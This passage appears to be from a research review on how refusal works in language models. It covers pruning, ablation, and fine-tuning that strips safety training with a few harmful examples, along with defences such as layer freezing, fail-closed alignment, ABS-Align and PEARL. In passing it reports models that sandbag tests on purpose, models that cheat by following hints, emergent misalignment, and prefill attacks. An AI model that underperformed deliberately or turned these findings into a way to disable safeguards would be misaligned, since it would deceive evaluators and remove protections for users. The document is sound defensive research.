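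After pruning, the models also refused requests they had previously answered. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusal rate on requests to explain why something was harmful rose from 1% to 99%. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to some that models learn to refuse, rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models rarely refused these finance questions, but they began many of their answers with an apology.

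Some of the pruned weights must therefore have been suppressing refusal, directly or indirectly. Suppose that a request for an explanation produces a refusal push of +4 and a compliance push of −5. These sum to −1, so the model answers. If pruning weakens the compliance push to −2, the sum becomes +2 and the model refuses, even though the refusal push is still +4.

Orgad and colleagues also pruned weights from the opposite end of their ranking, the ones that suppress harmful answers. The models then rarely refused and became more harmful. The researchers had used a single score, computed on one set of harmful answers, to find two small sets of weights whose removal changed the models' behavior in opposite directions.

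Sorting weights by sign would produce two opposing groups in any large network, because some weights make a given output more likely and others make it less likely. But the method does not guarantee that changing tiny sets of weights from either group will alter answers to new requests while leaving other abilities mostly intact. That finding is stronger evidence of opposition than the near-even split among neurons in the toxicity experiments, where random changes could explain much of the pattern.

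But one set of weights could still oppose another by gating it. The score includes indirect effects, so a pruned weight might have kept a refusal component from activating rather than outweighed its output. The spread of refusals is also consistent with a model that refuses by default and has lost part of what inhibits that default.

Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of an intact ability, and they tested whether refusal is as localized as that description suggests. Pruning the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers had the same effect as pruning them throughout the network. In Llama, pruning the harmful-answer weights had the full effect only when it covered a stretch of half the layers, and in the Qwen models no such stretch was enough. The harmful-answer weights are thus few but spread through much of the network.

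A narrow bottleneck is not necessarily a gate in the sense used here. A few layers could write the whole +8 push toward refusal while other layers write −6 toward compliance, and the model's behavior would still depend on the difference. To distinguish a gate from cancellation, researchers would have to find out whether the harmful-answer weights push toward compliance even while the model refuses. Refusal rates can miss this difference. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused every harmful request in the ability comparison both before and after pruning, as both accounts predict. The refusal gap would be more informative, because it can keep widening after the refusal rate has reached 100%.

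## Why fine-tuning weakens refusal

Companies routinely fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, and this can weaken refusal, just as the pruning and ablation that researchers use to study models can. Any account of how refusal works should also explain why fine-tuning weakens it so easily.

### Ten harmful examples, or none

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed the effect in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current commercial model, and in Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade. The shares before fine-tuning vary because the default instructions varied.

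| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes". They suggested two reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data might weaken refusal, but tested neither. The model might forget its safety training, or training for helpfulness might work against training for harmlessness. The second idea resembles cancellation, because a stronger push toward compliance could outweigh an unchanged push toward refusal.

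### A wrapper around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed a mechanism in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They worked with small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. In the main experiment, a model learned to count particular letters, mostly a's, in strings from an artificial grammar. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always contained one more b than a's.

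A model can get all of these strings right by counting the a's and adding one. This shortcut correctly gives 5 for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also gives 5 for a string with four a's and seven b's, which is wrong. Models that had rarely counted b's during pretraining did well only on strings where the shortcut works.

When Jain and colleagues pruned 5 to 15 neurons from these models, the models could count a's again and got worse at the new task. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the models' internal states. The researchers call the small addition from fine-tuning a "wrapper".

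When the fine-tuned models were trained to count a's again, those that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000. A model that had only ever learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

The pruning results, which show the wrappers most clearly, come from the models that had rarely counted b's. Those models recovered slowly, taking only a third fewer steps than the comparison model. The shortcut also requires counting a's, which favored preserving that ability during fine-tuning. By contrast, a model doesn't need to be able to write malware to refuse to write it. A wrapper that adds one to a count also doesn't oppose the count, so it is neither cancellation nor gating.

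Another experiment in the same paper is closer to safety training. Jain and colleagues took small models that wrote children's stories and trained them to stop including plot twists. One of their three methods cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. (The other two methods left twists in 31% to 69% of stories.) They then trained the models to write twists:

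| Steps of training on twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models started with the same behavior, but those with suppressed twists learned faster than the control, so they must have kept something useful from pretraining. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so testing only at the end would not have shown the difference.

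### Suppressed quickly, forgotten slowly

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that fine-tuning leaves old abilities alone, as the wrapper account suggests, but only for a while. They trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules.

The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their own output, but they could still process text that used them. When the earlier part of a sequence used deleted rules, the models still predicted a permitted continuation almost as well as possible. Their internal states were also nearly the same for a permitted expression and a deleted one with the same meaning. Both abilities faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

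A steady push and random drift depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. A steady push that moves a weight by η per step covers a distance D in D/η steps. Random steps of size η mostly undo each other, so the typical distance after t steps is only η√t, and covering D takes (D/η)² steps. If D/η is 100, the steady push needs 100 steps and the random drift 10,000. Luo and colleagues found that the time to suppress a rule scales as 1/η and the time to forget it as 1/η², which suggests that suppression comes from a steady push during training and forgetting from random drift.

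They saw a similar separation in a model they had trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. Nobody has shown how far ordinary safety training gets into the slow phase. If it gets far enough, it would not leave harmful abilities fully intact, though they clearly survive in the chat models researchers have tested.

### What the model still recognizes

If fine-tuning made a chat model forget its safety training, the model might no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this in the experiment behind the bank-robbery example. They made 138 fine-tuned copies of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. Refusal weakened in 84 copies, meaning that their rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

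Whether fine-tuning weakened refusal depended heavily on the kind of data. With LoRA, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 copies of the seven main models, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. Medical exam questions never did, and math word problems did in only one model. Alpaca and Dolly contain many kinds of requests, each followed by a direct answer, so they may teach a model to answer whatever it is asked. That wouldn't explain why math problems weakened refusal in one model.

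Cao and colleagues applied each original model's frozen harmfulness probes to its copies at two positions: the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues had found harmfulness, and the last token before the answer begins, where they had found the decision to refuse. (Chat software inserts a few standard tokens between the two.)

The probes separate the original models' states almost perfectly, so counting errors would reveal little. The researchers therefore measured how far apart the two groups are:

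d′ = (average score on harmful requests − average score on harmless requests) / spread of the scores

Suppose that harmful requests score +5 on average in the original model and harmless ones −5, with a spread of 1, so d′ is 10. After fine-tuning, the harmful average falls to 0, the harmless average stays at −5 and the spread grows to 1.25, so d′ falls to 4, or 40% of its original value. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, would still be above 99%. But a cutoff at 0, halfway between the original averages, would now miss half of the harmful requests.

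The real results were as follows:

| Median separation remaining | End of request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal weakened (84 copies) | 103% | 38% |
| Refusal held (54 copies) | 101% | 87% |

At the end of the request, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every copy, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. So forgetting the distinction these probes measure doesn't explain the loss of refusal. Just before the answer, the original cutoff missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the copies with weakened refusal.

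On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, the bank-robbery request scored 1.02 in the original Llama model just before the answer. The score fell to 0.52 in a copy trained on Alpaca, which complied, and stayed at 1.01 in a copy trained on math problems, which refused. But a low score doesn't always lead to compliance. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell to 0.30 in the same Alpaca copy, which still refused.

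### Which requests get through

After fine-tuning, harmful requests moved toward the harmless side, while harmless requests stayed where they were. This looks more like a signal specific to harmful requests shrinking in proportion to its size than like a uniform push toward compliance, which should have moved both groups. A model that relies on cancellation is most vulnerable to this sort of one-sided loss, but a failing gate could also produce it.

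The timing also fits a refusal decision that depends on a margin. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation just before the answer had fallen to about half after an eighth of the training, close to its final level. By then, harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. If refusal depends on a difference staying above zero, that difference can shrink considerably before it falls to zero for many requests.

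The original model's probe scores were little better than chance at predicting which requests a copy would later answer (AUROC 0.45 to 0.68). This fits less well with the idea that every request loses about the same share of its refusal signal, because the requests closest to the refusal threshold should then be answered first. The requests that were answered had moved further during fine-tuning rather than started closer to the threshold. But the probe score isn't the refusal gap, which Cao and colleagues did not measure in the original models.

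Some of the change is unrelated to harm. A probe for whether a request was long or short also lost separation just before the answer, keeping 58% where refusal weakened and 72% where it held. When the researchers fitted new harmfulness probes to the altered models, the new probes measured 67% of the original separation, compared with 38% for the earlier ones, so part of the apparent loss is information that had moved to other directions. The study also doesn't show that the change causes the loss of refusal, because the two could be separate effects of the same training.

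### Recognition without safety training

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), six chat models almost entirely stopped refusing after being fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. Frozen probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones most of the time (AUROC 0.75 to 0.995), although the probes' original cutoffs often failed.

As a control, they also fitted new probes to three base models that had never had safety training. These probes scored 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat versions. A classifier that used only the words in the request scored about 0.84. Most of the ability to tell the requests apart therefore comes from pretraining, and some of it requires little more than vocabulary. A probe that still works after fine-tuning shows that the model still recognizes harmful requests, which a model can do without ever having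 learned to refuse them.

The probes' near-perfect scores in the study by Cao and colleagues came partly from differences between the sources of harmful and harmless requests. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, and copies with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request.

### Finding the damage without being able to prevent it

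Lee and colleagues next looked for the layers where they could restore refusal. They ran the original model and its damaged copy on the same text, and replaced the copy's whole internal state at one layer with the original's, at every token. When they did this at an early layer, the copy still didn't refuse. When they did it at a layer past a certain depth, the copy refused almost as often as the original. The change was abrupt and came at a consistent depth for each model, around the middle of the network in four of the six and later in the others.

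This shows that the later layers of the damaged copy can still produce a refusal if they receive a healthy state. However, protecting the layers up to that depth did not protect refusal. The researchers froze those layers, at least half of each model, and repeated the harmful training on the rest. The six original models had refused at least 91% of harmful requests, and the partly frozen ones refused at most 4%.

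In the frozen models, the depth at which a healthy state restored refusal had moved above the frozen layers. Training had produced the same result in a different way. If refusal depends on a sum, the damage can occur in layers other than those where it usually does. Suppose the refusal gap is +2 and the harmful examples reward a gap of −2. Training can reach −2 by reducing the early layers' contribution by 4, or by leaving those layers unchanged and having the later layers add −4.

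Freezing didn't preserve refusals, but it did make the answers less harmful. Without freezing, 7% of answers contained no refusal phrase but were safe according to a separate classifier. With freezing, that share rose to 30%, and two-thirds of those answers included a legal or ethical warning. In one Olmo model, more than half of the answers were of this kind, while in Llama-3.1-8B fewer than a tenth were. Liu and colleagues saw a similar change from stock refusals to warnings when they ablated 50 neurons.

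Freezing worked much better when there were fewer harmful examples. After training on five of them, the partly frozen Llama model still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, compared with at most 5% without freezing. When the same number of layers was frozen at the other end of the network, the model refused only 16% to 24%. When trained on 100 examples, five of them harmful, the partly frozen model kept most of its refusals and still learned the intended task. The protection collapsed when the training data consisted of 25 harmful examples and nothing else. Freezing could therefore help a company whose data accidentally contain a little harmful material, but it would not stop someone who can choose how much to include.

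### Damage that can be subtracted

Another experiment looks at the weight changes themselves. Like the weight matrices that Wei and colleagues took apart, a LoRA update of rank 16 is a sum of 16 pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₁₆u₁₆v₁₆ᵀ

Each piece of an update reads from direction v and writes to direction u, and its singular value σ gives its size. After models had trained briefly on harmful examples, Lee and colleagues removed the two largest pieces from each update. Four models then went back to refusing 76% to 100% of harmful requests. Removing two random directions never brought refusal above 26%.

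Subtracting the whole update would restore the original model exactly, whatever the mechanism, so the result is interesting because removing only two pieces was enough. In Llama, however, those two pieces made up about two-thirds of the update's squared size, and the random removals did not remove an equal amount. Shrinking the update may have mattered as much as choosing the right directions.

The experiment shows that harmful fine-tuning can act as an offset added to weights that would otherwise still refuse. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal gap is positive, and fine-tuning lowers the gap from +2 to −3. If the two largest pieces of the update account for −4.5 of that change, removing them raises the gap to +1.5. But here the update opposes the original weights, which doesn't show that parts of the finished model oppose each other. An update that opened a gate would be just as easy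 to subtract.

How well the repair works also depends on what caused the damage. In Llama, it restored 99% of the original refusal rate after the standard training, 74% when training also changed the MLP layers, and 35% when this broader training ran longer. An attack designed with the repair in mind defeated it completely, so the damage can be compact but isn't always.

A simpler repair in activation space was less successful. When the researchers added the original refusal direction back into the damaged Llama model's residual stream, the model refused at most 37% of harmful requests. The same method restored refusal almost fully in a Qwen model, but that model also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests. In Llama at least, fine-tuning had disrupted more than this one direction.

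### Which side of the balance changes?

Refusal can fail because the push toward refusal weakens or because the push toward compliance grows. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to observe both in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. After extra safety training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered none of their harmful requests. They then fine-tuned all of its weights on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and it gave unsafe answers to 59.6% of the requests.

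Guo and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last, and compared the highest-scoring refusal token with the highest-scoring compliance token. In the safe model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and stayed ahead. They conclude that the refusal signal is still there but compliance overrides it.

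The scores can't establish that the compliance side of a cancellation grew stronger, although they seem to fit that account. A part of the model can promote refusal by lowering the score of "Sure". If a neuron that had lowered it by 4 stops activating, the score of "Sure" rises by 4 while the score of "Sorry" stays the same. On a graph, the refusal side's weakening would look like a stronger push toward compliance. Also, only differences between scores affect the output, so a higher refusal score doesn't make refusal more likely if the scores of other tokens rise by the same amount.

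Guo and colleagues also copied the safe model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. The model does almost nothing after the final layer except convert that layer's state into token scores, so copying the state would restore nearly the whole margin wherever the damage had occurred. The result therefore doesn't establish their claim that the final layer causes the change in behavior. In the models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned, the copies that lost refusal diverged from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network.

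Harmless datasets can weaken refusal even without examples that resemble harmful ones, though such examples make the damage worse. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights was least like that of harmful training. In a Llama model with a smaller amount of extra safety training, fine-tuning on these examples raised the unsafe rate to 54%, compared with 83% for random examples.

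In the model used for the layer-by-layer analysis, fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on a four-option general knowledge test from 63% to 47%, a loss of about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Some of the lost refusals may therefore be part of a broader loss of what the model had learned. With LoRA, training on the same number of examples raised the unsafe rate to only 11% and slightly raised the test score.

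### Does "quickly undone" mean "intact"?

Many researchers reason that if a little training brings harmful answers back, the model must have had the ability to give them all along. This inference is strong when the training data is harmless, as in the bank-robbery example, but training on harmful examples calls for a comparison with a model that never had the ability, like the control in the plot-twist experiment.

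*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares models that had gone through unlearning, training meant to remove an ability such as arithmetic or the use of Korean, with randomly initialized models that were then trained to imitate them. Both sets of models behaved the same way, but the original models relearned the ability quickly, while the imitators relearned it much more slowly. Two models can thus give the same answers while differing greatly in what their weights retain.

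Relearning speed measures how much of a head start a model has, not whether an ability is fully intact. Pruning damaged the way Orgad and colleagues' models produced harmful answers, but the models partly regained this ability after training on a few examples.

Training can undo an earlier change unintentionally, which may also matter here. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes small networks from which researchers had erased a concept. Training on unrelated concepts brought it back, and the weights moved almost exactly along the line of the change that had erased it. If safety training in large models is similar, ordinary fine-tuning might weaken refusal by partly reversing it. Ponkshe and colleagues found that math training and harmful training change many of the same directions, which fits this explanation but doesn't show a reversal.

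Refusal also returns quickly. After fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring the unsafe rate back to zero. This suggests that the parts of the model that produce refusal had survived, but 10 examples might also teach a model to refuse from scratch, so the same training on a base model would be a useful control. Guo and colleagues also found that starting the answer with an apology cut the unsafe rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, but this is weaker evidence because any language model tends to continue a refusal that has already begun.

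Even if both the harmful ability and the refusal mechanism survive, the model could rely on either cancellation or gating. The two models from the earlier worked example can both lose their refusals and regain them:

| Refusal push − compliance push | Cancellation | Gating |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 − 6 = +2 | 2.5 − 0.5 = +2 |
| After harmless fine-tuning | 5 − 6 = −1 | 2.5 − 6 = −3.5 |
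| After brief safety training | 8 − 6 = +2 | 2.5 − 0.5 = +2 |

Fine-tuning weakens the refusal push in the first model and disables the gate in the second. Both models keep the ability to give harmful help throughout, and a probe at the end of the request could detect harm equally well in both. Copying in the original model's internal state could restore refusal in either.

The cancellation and gating explanations differ on how large the compliance push is before fine-tuning, while the model still refuses. To test them, the compliance push in the original model could be compared with that in a fine-tuned copy, as proposed earlier for a model with its refusal direction deleted. A sharp rise after fine-tuning would point to gating. The copies that Cao and colleagues made would suit this test well, because those that kept refusing after harmless training could serve as controls.

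## What this structure means for robustness

Refusal that offsets an intact harmful ability isn't necessarily fragile. It fails only if a disturbance weakens the push toward refusal more than the push toward compliance, by enough to overcome the margin between them, and someone or something must be able to cause that disturbance. A random fault, a company's routine fine-tuning, an attacker who holds the weights and a user typing into a chat window differ greatly in their capacity to do so.

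### Why a fine balance can survive noise

In the earlier worked example, a model with pushes of +8 and −6 failed on about one request in 44 when each push varied by 10%. That calculation assumed that all parts of a push rise and fall together. If each push is instead the sum of 1,000 equal parts that each vary by 10% independently, most of the variation averages out. The standard deviation of the refusal gap falls from 1 to about 0.03, so the margin of 2 is more than 60 standard deviations.

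The same model would stop refusing if someone removed just over 250 of the 1,000 parts on the refusal side. It is almost immune to independent noise but vulnerable to anyone who can tell the two sides apart. With only four parts on each side, the standard deviation would be 0.5, and removing two refusal parts would be enough to stop the model refusing. A balance between fewer parts is therefore easier to upset, both by accident and on purpose.

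In a real network, noise in an early layer affects everything after it, so the contributions don't vary independently. Finding out how much of the noise averages out requires experiments.

### Refusal under random noise

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random noise to all the weights of four chat models: two Llama models, Mistral and Vicuna. They scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, then increased its strength step by step. Refusal hardly changed until the noise reached a certain strength, then collapsed almost at once. They call the region in which refusal holds a "safety basin" and found one in all four models.

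A yes-or-no decision should produce a flat region with a sharp edge. If noise lowers the refusal gap from +2 to +0.1, the model still refuses and an observer sees no change. The basin therefore shows that the gap stays positive under moderate noise, though the noise may still shrink it. Before any noise was added, all four models failed to refuse at most 2.5% of harmful requests, yet their basins differed in width and depth, so a low failure rate is a poor guide to the size of the gap.

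Peng and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, which makes their results beyond the edge harder to interpret. They report that the models still wrote fluently there, but fluent text without a refusal phrase doesn't necessarily help with a harmful request. Keyword counting also recorded some false refusals when a Llama-2 base model repeated the safety instructions in its prompt.

If refusal were more finely balanced than other abilities, noise should destroy it first. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares how general knowledge, math, coding and refusal hold up under noise. In the Llama and Qwen models, refusal survived about as much noise as basic language ability did, and more than coding did. In the Mistral model, refusal failed at much lower noise. Only the Mistral result looks like a fine balance breaking. The Llama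 and Qwen results don't rule out cancellation, since opposing effects spread across many small parts could survive this kind of noise, but they do count against the idea that refusal is always a model's most fragile ability.

Chen and colleagues also found that the flat regions appeared when they scored finished answers as right or wrong. When they used the model's probabilities instead, performance changed smoothly. This supports the idea that a threshold causes the sharp edge. However, they argue that thresholds don't fully explain the results, because the wording of answers often changed within the basin while the final answer stayed correct.

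Noise can also disrupt the suppression of an ability before it disrupts the ability itself. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests. Adding random noise to the weights can make such a model score higher, presumably because the noise disrupts the suppression. This doesn't establish that the suppression works by cancellation, because disabling a gate would have the same effect. The result also may not carry over to refusals, since refusing a request is a different behavior from deliberately doing badly on a test.

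Some accidental damage is not random. Companies approximate a model's activations to make it cheaper to run, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues found in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* that this can weaken safety. The errors depend on the activations, so they may not average out as independent noise would.

### Direction matters more than distance

The size of a change to the weights was a poor predictor of its effect on refusal in these experiments. In the work on Expected Safety Impact, adding noise to the most safety-critical 1% of weights weakened refusal far more than adding noise to a random 1%.

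Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison by moving whole models in different directions. They used an optimizer to find the most damaging direction they could, and every ability collapsed at the shortest distance they tried. The directions of real fine-tuning lay between this extreme and random noise. They took three from versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Direction of change | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|
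| The developer's own long-context version | Similar to random noise |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca's harmless instructions | Refusal lost sooner and more sharply |
| Ten steps of training on harmful examples | Refusal lost quickly, other abilities intact |

*AsFT* (2025) likewise found that models stay safe when their parameters move far along the line between an unaligned model and its safety-trained version, but become unsafe after a short move in harmful directions perpendicular to that line.

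Chen and colleagues' mathematics gives an idea of how large the difference can be. If a model stays safe on a share p of requests, on average, when every weight receives random noise with standard deviation σ, then after any fine-tuning that moves the weights by a total distance D, the same noised model stays safe on at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They estimate that Qwen2.5-7B stays safe at least 90% of the time with σ = 0.003. The formula then guarantees a rate above 50% only while D is less than about 0.0038. But noise of that strength on 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 250, more than 60,000 times as far. Since this is a worst-case guarantee, real fine-tuning can usually go much further without harm. Still, surviving a large random change provides almost no protection against a small change in the wrong direction.

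Peng and colleagues measure the basin with a score called VISAGE, which averages a model's safety over random directions and noise strengths. They report that models with higher scores stay safer after fine-tuning, and that refusal remains intact as long as fine-tuning stays within the basin. The second claim is nearly true by definition, because the basin is the region where the model is safe. A company that wants to know whether a particular fine-tuning run will stay inside needs to know how far the basin extends in that run's direction.

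*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that a single large update might cross the edge where many small ones would not. This assumes the small updates point in different directions. If they all push the same way, as in the fast suppression Luo and colleagues observed, they will reach the edge too.

### Training a model to refuse without its usual parts

If refusal is fragile because it depends on too little of the model, training could make it depend on more. In engineering, a system fails open if a partial fault makes it let everything through, and fails closed if the same fault makes it block everything. Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that chat models fail open, because deleting one direction can end most refusals even in models that have several refusal directions.

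Their training method repeats three steps:

1. Find a direction whose deletion stops the current model from refusing.
2. Delete that direction, along with all those from earlier rounds, from the model's internal states whenever it processes a harmful request.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

The deletion of directions stops after up to ten rounds, and the model can then use everything it has learned. Suppose that three separate mechanisms each contribute +8 to the refusal gap, while the compliance push stays at −6. The gap is then +18. Losing any two mechanisms would reduce it to +2, and the model would still refuse.

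Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six ways of rewording or disguising harmful requests. On average, these attacks produced harmful answers 28% of the time in the original models and 1.6% of the time in those hardened with their method. The best competing defense reached 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, but made models refuse more harmless requests. Coalson and Hong's method also caused some refusals of this kind. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Gemma-2-9B's compliance rate fell from 100% to 76%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 98% to 92%.

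In their most direct test of redundancy, they deleted all ten directions from the hardened Llama-3-8B at once, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to only 1%. They also trained a comparison model, deleting only the newest direction in each round. That model also had several directions that could trigger refusal when added, but deleting all ten raised its rate of harmful answers to 97%. Several refusal directions provide a backup only if each can work without the others, and nothing in ordinary training favors that independence.

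However, it isn't clear what the backup consists of. Five of the ten directions were almost inactive on harmful requests, and the model kept refusing with all ten removed. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have produced mechanisms that no single direction captures.

The redundancy extended to neurons. When the researchers pruned safety-critical neurons, three of four original models lost at least 85% of their refusals, by keyword count, while general accuracy fell by less than 8 points. In the hardened models, refusals fell that far only when pruning lowered general accuracy by about 19 points.

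Some of these tests let the attacker adapt. Three of the six attacks searched for prompts that worked on the hardened model, and the researchers computed new refusal directions after training. Deleting a new direction made the hardened Llama-3-8B give harmful answers up to 17% of the time, compared with 93% for the original. But these were standard attacks, not ones designed to defeat this defense, and the tests didn't include further fine-tuning.

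The same Llama model gave harmful help at least 83% of the time when the researchers supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. The training had taught it many ways to start a refusal, but apparently not how to stop a harmful answer once it had begun.

### Pruning neurons so that others learn to refuse

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, apply the same idea to neurons. Their method, ABS-Align, compares a model's activations on closely matched harmful and harmless requests to find the neurons whose activations differ most. It sets the highest-ranked of these to zero and trains the rest of the model with DPO to prefer safe answers. As training continues, it zeroes more of the original safety neurons until none are left, so that other parts of the model have to learn the task, and then restores all of them at the end.

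To test the result, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko searched the hardened models for safety neurons again and pruned whatever they found, over several rounds. The table gives StrongREJECT scores, counting the most harmful answer to each request from any round:

| | Original model | After ABS-Align | After ABS-Align, three times the pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
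| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The protection carried over to a different method of finding neurons, though less well in two of the models. With that method, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B but only from 0.89 to 0.44 in Qwen3-4B. Deleting the refusal direction also became much less effective in all four models. None of them refused more than 4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and scores on general tests changed little.

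Part of the improvement comes from more safety training. In Gemma-2-2B, the same DPO training without pruning reduced the score from 0.71 to 0.52, about 40% of the full method's gain. Pruning random neurons during training gave 0.50, and pruning all the safety neurons at the start instead of gradually gave 0.38. The gain therefore also depends on which neurons the method removes and on removing them gradually.

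Dashtbani and Dmitrienko call the test with three times the pruning an adaptive attack. The attacker in this test knows that refusal has spread to more neurons, but responds only by pruning more of them with the same search. An attacker who knew the method in detail might look for the neurons that had changed during hardening. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also exclude fine-tuning attacks from the study. Anyone who can prune a model's neurons can usually fine-tune it too, so these results don't show that the hardened models would be safe in an attacker's hands.

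Simpler training may be enough to create redundancy. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that, in a small OLMo 2 model, training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions, which makes deleting one of them less effective. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that many of the neurons behind a stock refusal are tied to its exact words.

### Learning to recover from a bad start

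*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests robustness to further training. Its method, PEARL, teaches a model to recover after it has begun to misbehave. PEARL takes bad answers from a misbehaving model, cuts each one off at a random point, and has the model in training continue from there. Reinforcement learning rewards continuations that return to good behavior. The model is also trained on ordinary prompts with no bad beginning.

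Rather than refusal, they studied two kinds of misbehavior that they had planted themselves. One model cheated on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The other had learned to write insecure code and then began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an example of emergent misalignment. Here are the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI:

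| Rate of misbehavior | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating (70.3% before suppression) | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| … after training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| … after training on 2,000 examples of cheating | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| Harmful answers (29.5% before suppression) | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| … after training on 18,000 examples of insecure code | 14.8% | 6.3% | under 2% |

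All three methods looked successful right after suppression, and the differences between them grew with further training. A company that tested its model only before release would have missed most of the difference. PEARL generates more practice answers per prompt than ordinary reinforcement learning, but it kept an advantage in the insecure-code experiment when He and colleagues had both methods generate the same number.

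PEARL wasn't always the most durable method. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better after the model was trained on 2,000 examples of cheating. He and colleagues attribute this to the hints being a narrow, visible target that ordinary examples can address directly.

Retraining a model on the data that taught it to misbehave is a demanding test, but it doesn't test PEARL against an adversary who knows about it and chooses the data and training method to defeat it. The misbehavior had also been added to the model recently, and a harmful ability from pretraining might come back more easily. PEARL's approach does address the weakness that remained in Coalson and Hong's Llama model, which kept helping once a harmful answer had started.

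### Leaving the ability out

None of these methods is designed to remove the harmful ability. If a model never learned something, an attacker can't recover it by disabling refusal and has to teach it instead. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats by filtering related text out of the pretraining data for several 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. The paper reports more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods applied after pretraining, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

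Filtering removed dangerous facts from the models but not the ability to read and reason about them, so the models could still use such facts when they appeared in the prompt, for example in web search results.

Unlearning takes less compute because it starts from a finished model, but it often leaves the information in the model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for this by retraining models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and then asking about others. The second group couldn't be guessed from the first, so the retraining couldn't simply teach the models the answers.

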